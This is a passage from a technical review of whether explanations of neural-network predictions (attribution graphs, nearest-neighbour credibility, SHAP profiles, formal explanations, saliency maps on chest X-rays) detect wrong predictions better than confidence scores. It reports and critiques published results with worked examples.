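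*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) compares a language model's attributions for tables of patient data with those of a second model built for such tables. The language model stated a confidence of 93.7% for every patient and was right about 68.3% of them. A detector trained on the differences between the two sets of attributions predicted the language model's errors with an AUROC of 0.71, while a simpler detector trained on the same differences reached 0.55. The stated confidence is a very easy baseline to beat, because a constant cannot rank patients. A harder test would be whether the attributions help predict errors when it is already known whether the two models disagree about a patient.

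The strongest results come from attributions to parts of the network instead of words. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, studied Llama 3.1 8B as it solved problems step by step. They replaced some of its components with transcoders, which do roughly the same computation using a small number of active features that people can often interpret. For each step, they traced which features influenced one another and the output. They then summarised the resulting graph in numbers, such as the number of active features and the strength of their influence, and trained a classifier on these to recognise wrong steps.

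The table compares this classifier's failure AUROC with those of two scores computed from the model's raw outputs, the highest softmax probability and energy. GSM8K is a collection of school math word problems.

| Task | Highest probability | Energy | Graph classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 0.588 | 0.511 | 0.759 |
| Arithmetic | 0.619 | 0.765 | 0.925 |
| GSM8K | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.702 |

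Labelled examples alone don't explain the gain, since two classifiers trained on the model's ordinary activations scored no more than 0.56 on any task. Output probabilities don't explain it either. They were among the graph classifier's features, but when Zhao and colleagues removed the group that contained them, the arithmetic score fell only from 0.925 to 0.896. However, none of their ten baselines used the activations of the transcoder features without the graph, so it is unclear whether tracing influence adds anything to knowing which features are active.

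In one case the graph also helped locate the cause of an error. When asked to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied the result by 7 too early. The classifier flagged that step, and the graph contained a very active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147.

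The classifier is still far from accurate enough for practical use. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it would have to flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% of those in GSM8K. Like Ye and Durrett's forest, it also transferred poorly between tasks. When trained on arithmetic and tested on GSM8K, it had a failure AUROC of 0.570, below the 0.626 for energy, which needs no training. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance, but that requires labelled errors from every task. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation for routine checking and present it as a way to study why models make mistakes.

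## Comparing an explanation with those of earlier correct predictions

A detector that learns from a model's mistakes needs labelled mistakes, and a good model makes few. A typicality check instead compares a new prediction's explanation with those of earlier correct predictions, which are easier to collect. Nobody has to decide which reasons are good, but this means the check misses errors like labelling a husky a wolf because of the snow, when the model also relied on snow in its correct wolf predictions.

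An unusual explanation may also mean only that the input is unlike the training data, not that the prediction is wrong. Much of the research in this area has tested whether unusual explanations can be used to detect such inputs, rather than wrong predictions.

### Support from similar training images

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, explain a prediction by pointing to the training images that the network processes most similarly. They store the activations of every layer for every training image. For a new image *x*, they find the *k* training images with the closest activations at each layer, and count how many of these neighbours disagree with a candidate label *j*:

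α(x, j) = Σ (number of the *k* neighbours whose label is not *j*), where the sum runs over all layers.

To tell whether a count is high, they compare it with the counts for a few hundred labelled images that the network did not see in training. This step comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out examples to measure how unusual a new one is. The result for each label is

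p(x, j) = share of held-out images whose own count, for their true label, is at least α(x, j).

The method chooses the label with the highest *p* and calls that value the credibility of the prediction.

In an invented example, a network has three layers, *k* is 5 and there are 20 held-out images. These are the neighbours of a new photograph:

| Layer | Neighbours labelled "wolf" | Neighbours labelled "husky" |
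|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 1 |
| Third | 5 | 0 |

Three neighbours disagree with "wolf" and 12 disagree with "husky". If eight of the 20 held-out images have three or more disagreeing neighbours, *p* is 0.40 for "wolf". If only one has 12 or more, *p* is 0.05 for "husky". The label is "wolf" because its *p* is higher, and the credibility is that *p*, 0.40. A photograph of a tractor might have eight wolves and seven huskies as neighbours. If only two held-out images have seven or more disagreeing neighbours, the credibility for the tractor is 0.10.

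This construction limits the number of flags. If new images come from the same source as the held-out ones, at most about 10% of them will have a credibility below 10%. This limit counts flags on correct and incorrect labels together. A credibility of 40% also doesn't mean a 40% chance of being right, because credibility can spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 even when nearly every label is correct.

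### What low credibility detects

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers from street photographs, and traffic signs, using 75 neighbours per layer. Choosing labels by neighbours changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points compared with the original networks.

Papernot and McDaniel grouped predictions on ordinary test images by credibility and plotted the accuracy of each group. The same plots for softmax probability came closer to the ideal line, on which accuracy equals confidence. They still prefer credibility because it uses more of its range, whereas the softmax probability was almost always above 80%. This argument is weak because credibility tends to spread out by construction. The plots also measure calibration, so they don't show which score ranks errors better. Bernhardt and colleagues compared rankings, and softmax clearly beat their distance-based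 score on two datasets.

Some apparent errors with high credibility were faults in the data. Papernot and McDaniel looked for images of digits and house numbers where their method's label had high credibility but differed from the official one. They found images whose official label was wrong or doubtful, such as a 4 labelled as a 9.

They then gave the networks images unlike the training data:

| Network trained on | Unusual images | Mean credibility | Mean softmax probability |
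|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | Animals and vehicles | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

Papernot and McDaniel conclude that credibility is the better warning. However, the two scores have different scales, so the one with the lower average on unusual images is not necessarily better at detecting them. The scores should be compared by how far each falls between ordinary and unusual images. Softmax probability also fell a long way, from above 80% on most ordinary images to between 31% and 52% on unusual ones.

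The rotated digits also show that an unusual input does not always lead to an error. Any label the network gives a letter is wrong, because none of the ten digits is correct, but a tilted 7 is still a 7, and flagging it is a false alarm if the network labels it correctly.

Conversely, a wrong label can have a typical explanation. Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a well-known network labelled "basketball". They retrieved the ten most similar training images with that label. These showed basketball players, often in white and with their arms in similar positions, and a ball of similar colour in the air. When they cropped out the ball, the label changed to "racket", and the most similar images showed tennis players on green lawns. The retrieved images show how a wrong label can rest on features that usually go with it. They don't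 show how much support the other labels had, because Papernot and McDaniel searched only among images with the predicted label.

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, found a similar pattern in text. They applied the neighbour method to language tasks and measured each word's importance by how much removing it reduced the share of agreeing neighbours. One task was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another. "Nobody" is common in the contradicting sentences of that dataset, and it was the most important word every time it appeared in one. If the network wrongly labelled another sentence a contradiction because it contained "nobody", the explanation would look typical.

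### Profiles of the evidence for spam

A check can also compare feature attributions directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for spam filters in *X-MAP*. Their filters were logistic regression, support vector machine and naive Bayes models, which are simpler than neural networks, so the results may not carry over.

The method works as follows:

1. SHAP gives each word, phrase and structural feature (such as the number of digits) a contribution towards "spam" or "legitimate".
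2. For each label, a program takes the 200 highest-ranked features and groups them into ten topics, putting together features that tend to contribute to the same messages.
3. It adds up a message's contributions by topic and divides by their total, which gives each topic's share of the evidence.
4. It averages these shares over correctly labelled spam, and separately over correctly labelled legitimate messages.
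5. It measures how far a new message's shares are from the average for its predicted label.

The measure in the last step is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of shares *p* and *q*, with *m* as their average, it is

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), where the sums run over the topics.

With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the messages have no topics in common. Here is an invented example with three topics:

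| | Prizes | Phone numbers | Money | Divergence from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for correctly labelled spam | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Message about winning a holiday | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.01 |
| Friend's message about repaying a loan | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.40 |

If the filter labels both messages "spam", the high divergence of the friend's message is a warning.

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to enlarge a public collection of text messages so that its two labels were balanced. On this collection, wrong predictions had less typical profiles than correct ones. The table gives the average divergences.

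| Model | "Spam", right | "Spam", wrong | "Legitimate", right | "Legitimate", wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.205 | 0.549 | 0.054 | 0.121 |
| Support vector machine | 0.177 | 0.457 | 0.106 | 0.192 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.241 | 0.606 | 0.120 | 0.200 |

The groups overlap more for the "legitimate" labels. With logistic regression, the gap between right and wrong "spam" labels is about 2.4 times the typical spread within each group, compared with 1.3 times for "legitimate" labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that spam which gets past a filter often lacks strong signs of spam, so its explanation resembles that of a legitimate message.

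### The comparison with confidence

Zhang and colleagues compared these divergences with three confidence detectors. All three detectors gave identical results because, with two classes, they depend on the same output probability. Zhang and colleagues also tried seven versions of the profile that replace the topic shares with measures of uncertainty about the topics. The table gives failure AUROCs, and its last column shows the best result among the original profile and these seven versions.

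| Model and label | Confidence | Original profile | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, "spam" | 0.937 | 0.941 | 0.976 |
| Logistic regression, "legitimate" | 0.937 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Support vector machine, "spam" | 0.973 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Support vector machine, "legitimate" | 0.903 | 0.789 | 0.803 |
| Naive Bayes, "spam" | 0.982 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Naive Bayes, "legitimate" | 0.864 | 0.728 | 0.728 |

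Confidence did better in five of the six comparisons, even against the best version of X-MAP. The exception was logistic regression's "spam" labels, where the original profile was slightly better than confidence and the best version for these labels was much better. When set to reject 95% of the wrong "spam" labels, that version rejected 9% of the right ones, while confidence rejected 63%. But with the other two models, the same version ranked "spam" labels less well than the original profile did, so a user could not have known in advance to choose it.

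The profiles may do worse alone because dividing by the total of a message's SHAP contributions removes information about confidence. The total measures how far the model's output is from its average, so it is closely tied to confidence. Without it, a message with weak evidence for spam can have the same profile as one with overwhelming evidence. For the same reason, the profile could contain information that confidence lacks, which would make the two useful in combination.

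Zhang and colleagues tested the confidence detector and X-MAP together. The confidence detector first rejected 95% of the errors, along with many correct predictions. X-MAP then readmitted the rejected messages that had typical profiles. The table shows the results with the original profile, and its totals are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Errors rejected | Of these, readmitted | Correct predictions rejected | Of these, readmitted |
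|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 506 | 78 | 957 | 903 |
| Support vector machine | 188 | 100 | 3,055 | 2,631 |
| Naive Bayes | 281 | 214 | 3,204 | 3,038 |

This worked well with logistic regression, where the final set of rejected messages contained 428 errors and only 54 correct predictions. With naive Bayes, the system readmitted three quarters of the errors it had caught. According to the paper's abstract, X-MAP recovers up to 97% of wrongly rejected predictions "with moderate leakage", but every version that reached 97% used naive Bayes and readmitted 51% to 68% of the errors.

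Loosening the confidence threshold would also readmit many correct predictions at the cost of some errors, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare this with using the profiles. For logistic regression, the profiles add something if confidence alone, with its threshold loosened until it catches 428 errors, would still reject more than 54 correct predictions.

They offer one other piece of evidence that the profiles complement confidence. Among the messages rejected for low confidence, the original profile ranked logistic regression's "spam" labels with an AUROC of 0.95. They did not report how well confidence ranked the same messages. Also, for five of the eight versions, logistic regression's results on the rejected messages match those on the full test set to four decimal places, which looks like a copying mistake.

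### Detectors trained on explanation maps

One can train a second network to recognize normal explanations instead of measuring each explanation's distance from an average. *ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses five attribution methods to produce saliency maps for an image classifier, and trains a separate detector for each combination of method and class. In one design, the detectors learn to distinguish the maps of correct predictions from those of images altered to fool the classifier. In the other, they are trained only on maps of correct predictions and learn to compress and rebuild them, and a map that a detector rebuilds badly counts as abnormal. Both designs flag an image if any of the five detectors for its predicted class finds an abnormal map.

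Both designs caught at least 98% of the altered images from each of six attacks and flagged fewer than 1.1% of the ordinary images that the classifier labelled correctly. When an attacker also tried to make one of the five maps look normal, the average detection rate was still above 88%.

As with Nanda and colleagues' check, success on altered images is weak evidence that the method catches ordinary mistakes. The CIFAR-10 classifier got 15.5% of the unaltered test images wrong, but the results leave out these mistakes, because the detection rates cover only altered images and the false-alarm rates cover only correct predictions. Papernot and McDaniel's experiments suggest one reason altered images may be easier to catch than ordinary mistakes. In the early layers, many altered images still had neighbours from their original class, and the change built up only in later layers.

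### Unusual inputs and ordinary mistakes

The largest gains over confidence come from tests on out-of-distribution images, which belong to none of the classes the network knows. *GAIA* (2023) detects these images from the gradients behind many saliency maps, which measure how strongly each activation affects the predicted class's score. For familiar images, many of these gradients are exactly zero, because much of what the network computes does not affect the label. Far fewer are zero for unfamiliar images, so the explanation spreads over many irrelevant features. One version of GAIA scores an image by its share of nonzero gradients and needs no record of earlier predictions.

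FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images a method accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the method's FPR95 averaged 3.3% over five collections of unfamiliar images, compared with 50.6% for softmax probability. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 29.1% and 82.8%. The method did less well on transformers, the type of network behind most recent models, because attribution methods don't suit them as well.

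The gains were also smaller when the unfamiliar images looked more like the training data. In both tests, the hardest collection was TinyImageNet, which contains small photographs of everyday things, as CIFAR does. With a second type of network, the method did worse than softmax on that collection. It accepted 53.3% of the images when the network was trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.1% for softmax, and 87.1% when it was trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.9% for softmax. Ordinary mistakes are even harder to detect in this respect, because they involve images from the same source as the training data.

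*GAIA* computes its score from an existing network's gradients. *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) instead trains an extra network to draw heatmaps that mark familiar and unfamiliar regions, and scores images from those heatmaps. The heatmaps don't explain why the classifier chose its label.

How much such detectors help depends on how many unfamiliar inputs a system receives. Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 950 familiar images wrong and also receives 50 images from unknown classes, which it cannot classify correctly. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch 50 of the 145 errors and raise no false alarms. If all the images were familiar, it would catch no errors.

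Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed their softmax baseline to detect both errors and unfamiliar inputs. But Bernhardt and colleagues found that scores that had been better at detecting unfamiliar inputs in earlier studies were not necessarily better at detecting errors on familiar ones. Jaeger and colleagues recommend testing any score meant to catch a classifier's failures against a realistic mix of their causes.

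*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) tests whether the number of pixels in a formal explanation can be used to detect both ordinary errors and images from outside the training data. A formal explanation is a set of pixels that, if left unchanged, guarantees the label against any change to the other pixels within a set limit. The number of pixels detected images from outside the training data better than softmax probability did. For ordinary errors, it was only competitive with confidence in tests on handwritten digits and traffic signs, each with 500 right and 500 wrong predictions.

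## Testing whether the cited evidence carries the prediction

Another way to check an explanation is to change the part of the input it cites and run the network again. If a heatmap highlights the snow as the basis for the label "wolf", a program can paint out the snow and test whether the label changes.

If the label changes when the snow is removed, that suggests the explanation was accurate, because the network did depend on the snow. But it also suggests the prediction was fragile, because removing one cue was enough to change it. Researchers have built checks on both interpretations, though only fragility helps judge whether the prediction is right.

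### Removing the cited evidence

Munir, Siddiqui and colleagues (2019), in *TSXplain*, took the first reading. Their network labels a series of sensor readings from a machine as normal or anomalous. When the label is "anomalous", the system finds the readings where a small change would affect the output most, and a set of rules turns them into a written explanation. It then tests the explanation:

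1. It replaces the cited reading with a value on the straight line between its neighbours.
2. It runs the network on the edited series.
3. If the label flips to "normal", it reports high confidence in the explanation. Otherwise it reports low confidence.

Suppose the network labels the temperatures 20, 21, 58, 23 and 22 abnormal, and the explanation cites the 58. The program replaces the 58 with 22, and the explanation passes if the network now labels the series normal.

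Munir and colleagues ran this test on artificial data with 50 readings from each of three sensors, where the anomalies were single abnormal readings. The network recognised 1,511 of the 1,696 anomalous series in the test set. Removing the cited reading flipped the label in 1,104 of those (73.0%), and removing the readings on either side as well flipped it in 1,319 (87.3%). A randomly chosen reading would rarely be the abnormal one, so the explanations usually cited the right place.

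These figures cannot show a link to errors, because all 1,511 labels were correct. The network also labelled 185 anomalous series "normal", but the system never checked them because it explains only "anomalous" labels. It would have checked any normal series that the network labelled "anomalous", but Munir and colleagues did not count those.

The test would probably pass many of these false alarms. If a harmless bump makes the network label a normal series anomalous, smoothing out the bump should bring back the label "normal", and the system will report high confidence in the wrong label. The test can also fail a correct label. If a series has two large spikes, the network may still label it anomalous after the program removes either one, so the explanation fails even though the evidence for the label is unusually strong. Redundant evidence causes the same problem when researchers delete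 steps from a language model's written reasoning.

### Changing the evidence at random

In *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019) treat a label that changes easily as a warning. They make many altered copies of an input and report the share that keep the original label. They concentrate the changes on the features that matter most, because random changes to an image with thousands of pixels would mostly hit pixels that have no effect.

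For a feature with value *x(j)* and attribution *A(j)*, the probability of changing it is

P(j) = |A(j) / x(j)| / Σ |A(k) / x(k)|, where the sum runs over all features *k*.

Changing a feature means setting it to a baseline value, such as black for a pixel. The attribution methods measure a feature's contribution relative to this baseline. The contribution is roughly the feature's distance from the baseline multiplied by the average effect of a one-unit change. When the baseline is zero, dividing the contribution by *x(j)* therefore leaves this average effect, which is how sensitive the network is to the feature.

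In this invented example, the attributions add up to a score of 6, and the label stays the same as long as the score is above 3. Each copy changes one feature.

| Feature | Value | Attribution | Probability of change | Score after the change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 50% | 2 | changes |
| B | 1 | 1 | 25% | 5 | stays |
| C | 4 | 2 | 12.5% | 4 | stays |
| D | 2 | −1 | 12.5% | 7 | stays |

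About half the copies keep the label, so the confidence is 50%. If the label needed a score of only 1, no single change would overturn it and the confidence would be 100%. So the result depends partly on how far the score is above the threshold, which an ordinary confidence score already measures.

The probabilities in the formula add up to one, so each altered copy has one changed feature on average. Changing one pixel in a photograph would seldom affect its label, and the experiments may have changed more. In the paper's main illustration, Jha and colleagues masked the top 0.2% and then the top 4% of attributions in a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, and the label stayed "yawl". They then added a patch designed to make networks label images "banana". The network labeled the patched photograph "banana", but it labeled many altered copies "yawl". The project's poster, *Self Improving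 Cyber Physical System*, reports that masking 0.4% of the attributions changed nearly 80% of the labels on images with such patches.

Patches suit this method because one small region causes the whole wrong answer. Jha and colleagues also took a network trained on handwritten digits and tested it on images of other things. The method's confidence was above 0.85 for 70% of ordinary digits, 19% of pictures of clothes and 26% of printed letters. A system that flagged every image without confidence above 0.85 would catch most of the clothes and letters, but it would also flag 30% of the digits. If the network labels at least 90% of digits correctly, at least two thirds of those flagged digits are false alarms.

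The confidence fell along with accuracy as the rotation of the digits increased to 50 degrees. The paper does not report how well the confidence separated right from wrong labels on ordinary images, or whether it did so better than softmax probability. It compares the confidence with a calibrated confidence score on digits rotated by 50 degrees, but only by plotting how the two scores were distributed.

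Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) reviewed the method in a report for Britain's defence research laboratory on autonomous systems. They doubt that it would catch an unfamiliar input if the network's answer happened to be stable around it, or if the input got the same label as the baseline. For instance, if a network labels a black image "1", blacking out parts of a letter that it has also labelled "1" may never change the label. A black baseline also can't test whether a digit's label depended on the gaps between its strokes. Filling the gaps in a 3 makes it an 8, but blacking out pixels can only remove strokes.

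A high score can also come from a bad explanation. If the attributions point to irrelevant pixels, changing those pixels won't change the label, and the prediction will look safe. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore require evidence that the attributions are accurate. Among the attribution methods Jha and colleagues tested on images of clothes and letters, a version of SHAP did slightly better than a method based on averaged gradients, and plain gradients did worst.

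Roy, Chergui and Verikoukis (2022), in *TEFL*, use the same measure to judge the faithfulness of explanations for a system that allocates resources in mobile networks. They count unchanged decisions in the explanation's favour, whereas Munir and colleagues count them against it, as in the usual deletion test of faithfulness.

### Counting the pixels that guarantee a label

Random changes can miss the one that would flip the label. A formal explanation comes with a proof that covers every change, within a set limit, to the pixels outside it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether the number of pixels in the explanation reveals mistakes. (*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* is a later version of the same paper.)

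The method works as follows:

1. It ranks the pixels by how much a change within the limit could lower the label's score.
2. Starting with the least sensitive pixel, it tries to prove that the label cannot change if this pixel and all those already freed vary at the same time.
3. If the proof succeeds, the pixel becomes free. If not, it stays fixed.
4. The pixels that are still fixed at the end form the explanation.

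For example, suppose an image has five pixels, and changing each one within the limit could cut the label's lead over the runner-up by at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. If the lead is 1.1, the method can free the first four pixels, which together could cut it by at most 1.0, so the explanation contains only the fifth. If the lead is 0.4, the method can free only the first two, so the explanation contains the other three.

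Large explanations therefore tend to go with small leads, which usually mean low confidence. But an explanation's size also depends on how sensitive the network is, so it could provide information that confidence doesn't. If every pixel had twice the effect, the image with a lead of 1.1 would also need three fixed pixels, although its confidence would be the same.

Wrong labels came with larger explanations. The table gives average explanation sizes for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits when each free pixel can change by up to 5%. Wu and colleagues tested one network trained in the ordinary way and another also trained on images altered to fool it.

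| Training | Test images | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 177 | 399 |
| Ordinary | Altered | 466 | 562 |
| With altered images | Ordinary | 128 | 311 |
| With altered images | Altered | 299 | 536 |

A threshold on explanation size that works for one kind of image would not work well for another. With ordinary training, correct predictions on altered images had larger explanations on average than incorrect predictions on unaltered images. The size also depends on the program that computes the explanation. For one traffic-sign network, a better ranking of the pixels reduced the average size from 529 to 334 pixels. The program also keeps a pixel in the explanation whenever the proof software fails to produce a result, so some explanations may be large only because the proof was hard.

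In the error-detection test, where half of the predictions were wrong, Wu and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise errors from the confidence score and the explanation size together. For both digits and traffic signs, they trained on 700 predictions and tested on 300. A nearest-neighbour classifier was right 82% of the time on digits and 73% on traffic signs, and a support vector machine reached 83% and 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

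These results don't show that size adds anything to confidence, because Wu and colleagues report no classifier trained on confidence alone. Used by itself, size was only competitive with confidence, so confidence alone would probably account for much of these results. The test sets were also too small to show a modest gain. With 300 predictions, the margin of error is about four percentage points for the 83% and five for the 75%.

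In everyday use, far fewer than half of a network's predictions are wrong. The digit network with ordinary training was right 93.8% of the time, so 1,000 digits would include about 62 errors. A detector that correctly judged 83% of the right labels and 83% of the wrong ones would catch about 51 of those errors but also flag about 159 correct labels, so about three quarters of its flags would be false alarms.

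The images that need no fixed pixels may be more useful. For these, the proof covers changes to the whole image at once. With the network trained on altered images, 52.3% of the correct predictions on ordinary digits needed no fixed pixels, compared with only 2% of the wrong ones. That network was 92.9% accurate, so a system that kept only these predictions would keep about 49% of all predictions, and about 99.7% of those kept would be right. The 49% of predictions with the highest confidence might be just as accurate, but Wu and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

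Computing the explanations is slow. It took an average of 28 seconds per image for a digit network with two hidden layers of ten units each, and about four minutes for a small traffic-sign network built from image filters. Computing them for large modern networks is not yet feasible.

### Rules that make the prediction

All these methods explain a prediction the network has already made. Norelli, Mariani and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory Learning*, built a system that has to find an explanation first and then uses it to predict. They tested it on a game called Odeen, in which some rows of coloured shapes fit a secret rule and others don't. Each row has six places, and each place is empty or holds a red or blue square or pyramid. One rule is "at least one square at the right of a red pyramid".

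The player sees 32 rows, each marked as fitting a rule or not, and must then mark 1,176 new ones. The system's first network proposes about 300 rules in words, based on the 32 examples. Its second network, the interpreter, determines whether a row fits a given rule. The system keeps the proposed rule that agrees with the most examples and has the interpreter apply it to the new rows.

Here is how two proposed rules fare on three invented examples, shortened to the shapes they contain:

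| Row | Correct mark | "At least one red shape" | "Exactly one pyramid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red pyramid, blue square | fits | fits | fits |
| Two red squares | doesn't fit | fits | doesn't fit |
| Blue pyramid | fits | doesn't fit | fits |

The first rule gets two rows wrong. The second agrees with all three, so the system would use it.

Norelli and colleagues counted a game as solved if the system's marks were closer to those of the secret rule than to those of any other rule among the roughly 25,000 in the game's language. The system solved 880 of 1,132 games. In a stricter version, the system used a rule only if the rule agreed with all 32 examples, and otherwise gave no answer. This version solved 861 games and abstained on the other 271, giving up 19 right answers and avoiding 252 wrong ones.

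No other check in this field comes close to that result, but the result depends on unusual conditions. In this game, the secret rule can always be written in the game's language, and every rule with a different meaning conflicts with at least one of the 32 examples. A rule that passes the check must therefore be the right one, provided the interpreter reads it correctly. If the first network fails to propose the right rule, the system abstains instead of making a mistake.

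Photographs of animals have no such guarantee. The rule "a wolf if there is snow" agrees with all 20 of Ribeiro and colleagues' training photographs, so it would have passed even this strict check.

The interpreter also has to be almost perfect, as it was in this experiment. When Norelli and colleagues trained it on 500 rules instead of 1,438, it marked only about 92% of rows correctly, even when given the right rule. If its mistakes were independent and evenly spread, its labels under the right rule would match all 32 examples only about 8% of the time, so the strict version would abstain on nearly every game.

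Most importantly, the rule produces the answer, so rejecting the rule removes the basis for the answer. Rejecting an explanation added afterwards does not, because the prediction was made without it. A heatmap for one photograph also applies only to that photograph, so it can't be tested on others.

Norelli and colleagues also trained a single network to both mark the rows and write out a rule, without using that rule to make the marks. It solved 22.5% of the games, but its written rule was right in only 3.5%. Rejecting every answer with a wrong rule would therefore have thrown out at least 84% of the network's right answers.

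## Whether saliency maps in the right place mean a right answer

A program can test whether a heatmap highlights a sensible part of an image, even though one image's heatmap can't be tested on other images. On a chest X-ray, the sensible part is the chest. If a network predicts pneumonia and its heatmap highlights a corner of the film, the network may have responded to a mark left by the equipment instead of signs of disease.

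Chapagai and colleagues tested this idea on patients from three sites and fixed three hypotheses before the analysis. They expected heatmaps to concentrate less on the chest at a new hospital, and less when the network wrongly reported a condition than when it was right. They also expected that adding this concentration to the network's confidence would help detect errors at new hospitals. The first two hypotheses held only in part, and the third failed.

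### Measuring how much of a map lies on the chest

The researchers trained DenseNet-121, a network built from image filters, and ViT-B/16, a transformer, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on X-rays from other NIH patients and from two outside collections: CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital in California, and VinDr-CXR, from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, each network made a separate yes-or-no prediction for each of up to 12 conditions, for a total of 303,768 predictions per network.

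A finding is positive when the network's score for a condition passes a threshold tuned on NIH data. The main analysis covers these positive findings, many of which were wrong. Among DenseNet's positive findings, 64% were false on NIH, 47% on CheXpert and 57% on VinDr-CXR.

Another program outlined the lungs and heart on each X-ray, and Chapagai and colleagues drew a slightly larger region around them. They then calculated the anatomical enrichment of each heatmap:

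E = (share of the attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers).

If the region covers half the image and contains 80% of the attribution, the enrichment is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Attribution spread evenly over the image gives 1, and the maximum here is 2. Dividing by the region's share of the image matters because hospitals frame the chest differently. A uniform map puts 70% of its attribution on the chest if the chest fills 70% of the image.

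DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps nearly always highlighted the chest more strongly than the rest of the image. Fewer than 3% of its positive findings had an enrichment below 1, and the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both right and wrong findings. A check that flagged only maps centred outside the chest would therefore have flagged almost nothing. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps were much closer to uniform, so Chapagai and colleagues treated LIME and SHAP as the main explanations for that network.

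A saliency map can highlight the chest and still miss the disease. Radiologists at Stanford outlined 520 findings, and the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, chose a point inside the outline 88.8% of the time. An automatic check cannot apply this stricter test to a new X-ray, because nobody has outlined the disease yet.

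### The comparison with confidence

The confidence score here is the margin, the distance between the network's score and its decision threshold. The table gives failure AUROCs for positive findings, using Grad-CAM. Its last column compares two formulas fitted on NIH patients, one with enrichment and one without. Both also include how much the output changes when the image is mirrored.

| Network and site | Margin | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment (95% interval) |
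|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.0022 (−0.0011 to 0.0052) |
| DenseNet, CheXpert | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.0087 (−0.0205 to 0.0044) |
| DenseNet, VinDr-CXR | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.0233 (−0.0315 to −0.0155) |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.0002 (−0.0023 to 0.0024) |
| Transformer, CheXpert | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.0048 (−0.0004 to 0.0104) |
| Transformer, VinDr-CXR | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.0017 (−0.0037 to 0.0068) |

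Enrichment ranked findings about as well as chance in five of the six rows. It was informative for DenseNet at VinDr-CXR, but there too it was worse than the margin, and adding it made detection worse. The highest upper limit in the last column is 0.0104, so the data rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. Few null results in this field are as precise, because most other tests are too small to exclude a useful gain.

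The margin was useful, though not a strong signal either. At VinDr-CXR, 56.6% of DenseNet's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, and keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. At NIH, choosing by enrichment slightly raised the share of false findings, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

The pattern also appeared with LIME and SHAP explanations, which Chapagai and colleagues computed for up to 500 X-rays per site. For DenseNet, the failure AUROC of enrichment rose from 0.496 at NIH to 0.600 at VinDr-CXR with LIME, and from 0.454 to 0.556 with SHAP. For the transformer, it stayed between 0.470 and 0.544 with both methods at every site.

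The maps also depended on what the networks had learned. When the researchers replaced the weights of DenseNet's last layer with random numbers, the new Grad-CAM maps barely resembled the old ones, with an average correlation of 0.03.

### Why the check did harm in Hanoi

Among NIH findings with similar margins and results on the mirrored image, those with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the formula gave enrichment a small negative weight. In Hanoi, findings with concentrated maps were right more often, so the formula lowered scores it should have raised. The failure AUROC fell from 0.669 to 0.646.

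The mirror test didn't transfer to Hanoi either, where it scored 0.489 by itself. The margin alone scored 0.685, higher than both formulas. A hospital using the most elaborate of these detectors would have scored about four points lower than one using only the margin.

Such a reversal can happen without any change in how the network processes an X-ray, because the typical enrichment of its maps differs between conditions. For an enlarged heart, DenseNet's median enrichment was about 1.94 on both NIH and VinDr-CXR. For infiltration, a hazy patch in the lung, it was 1.44 on NIH and 1.33 on VinDr-CXR.

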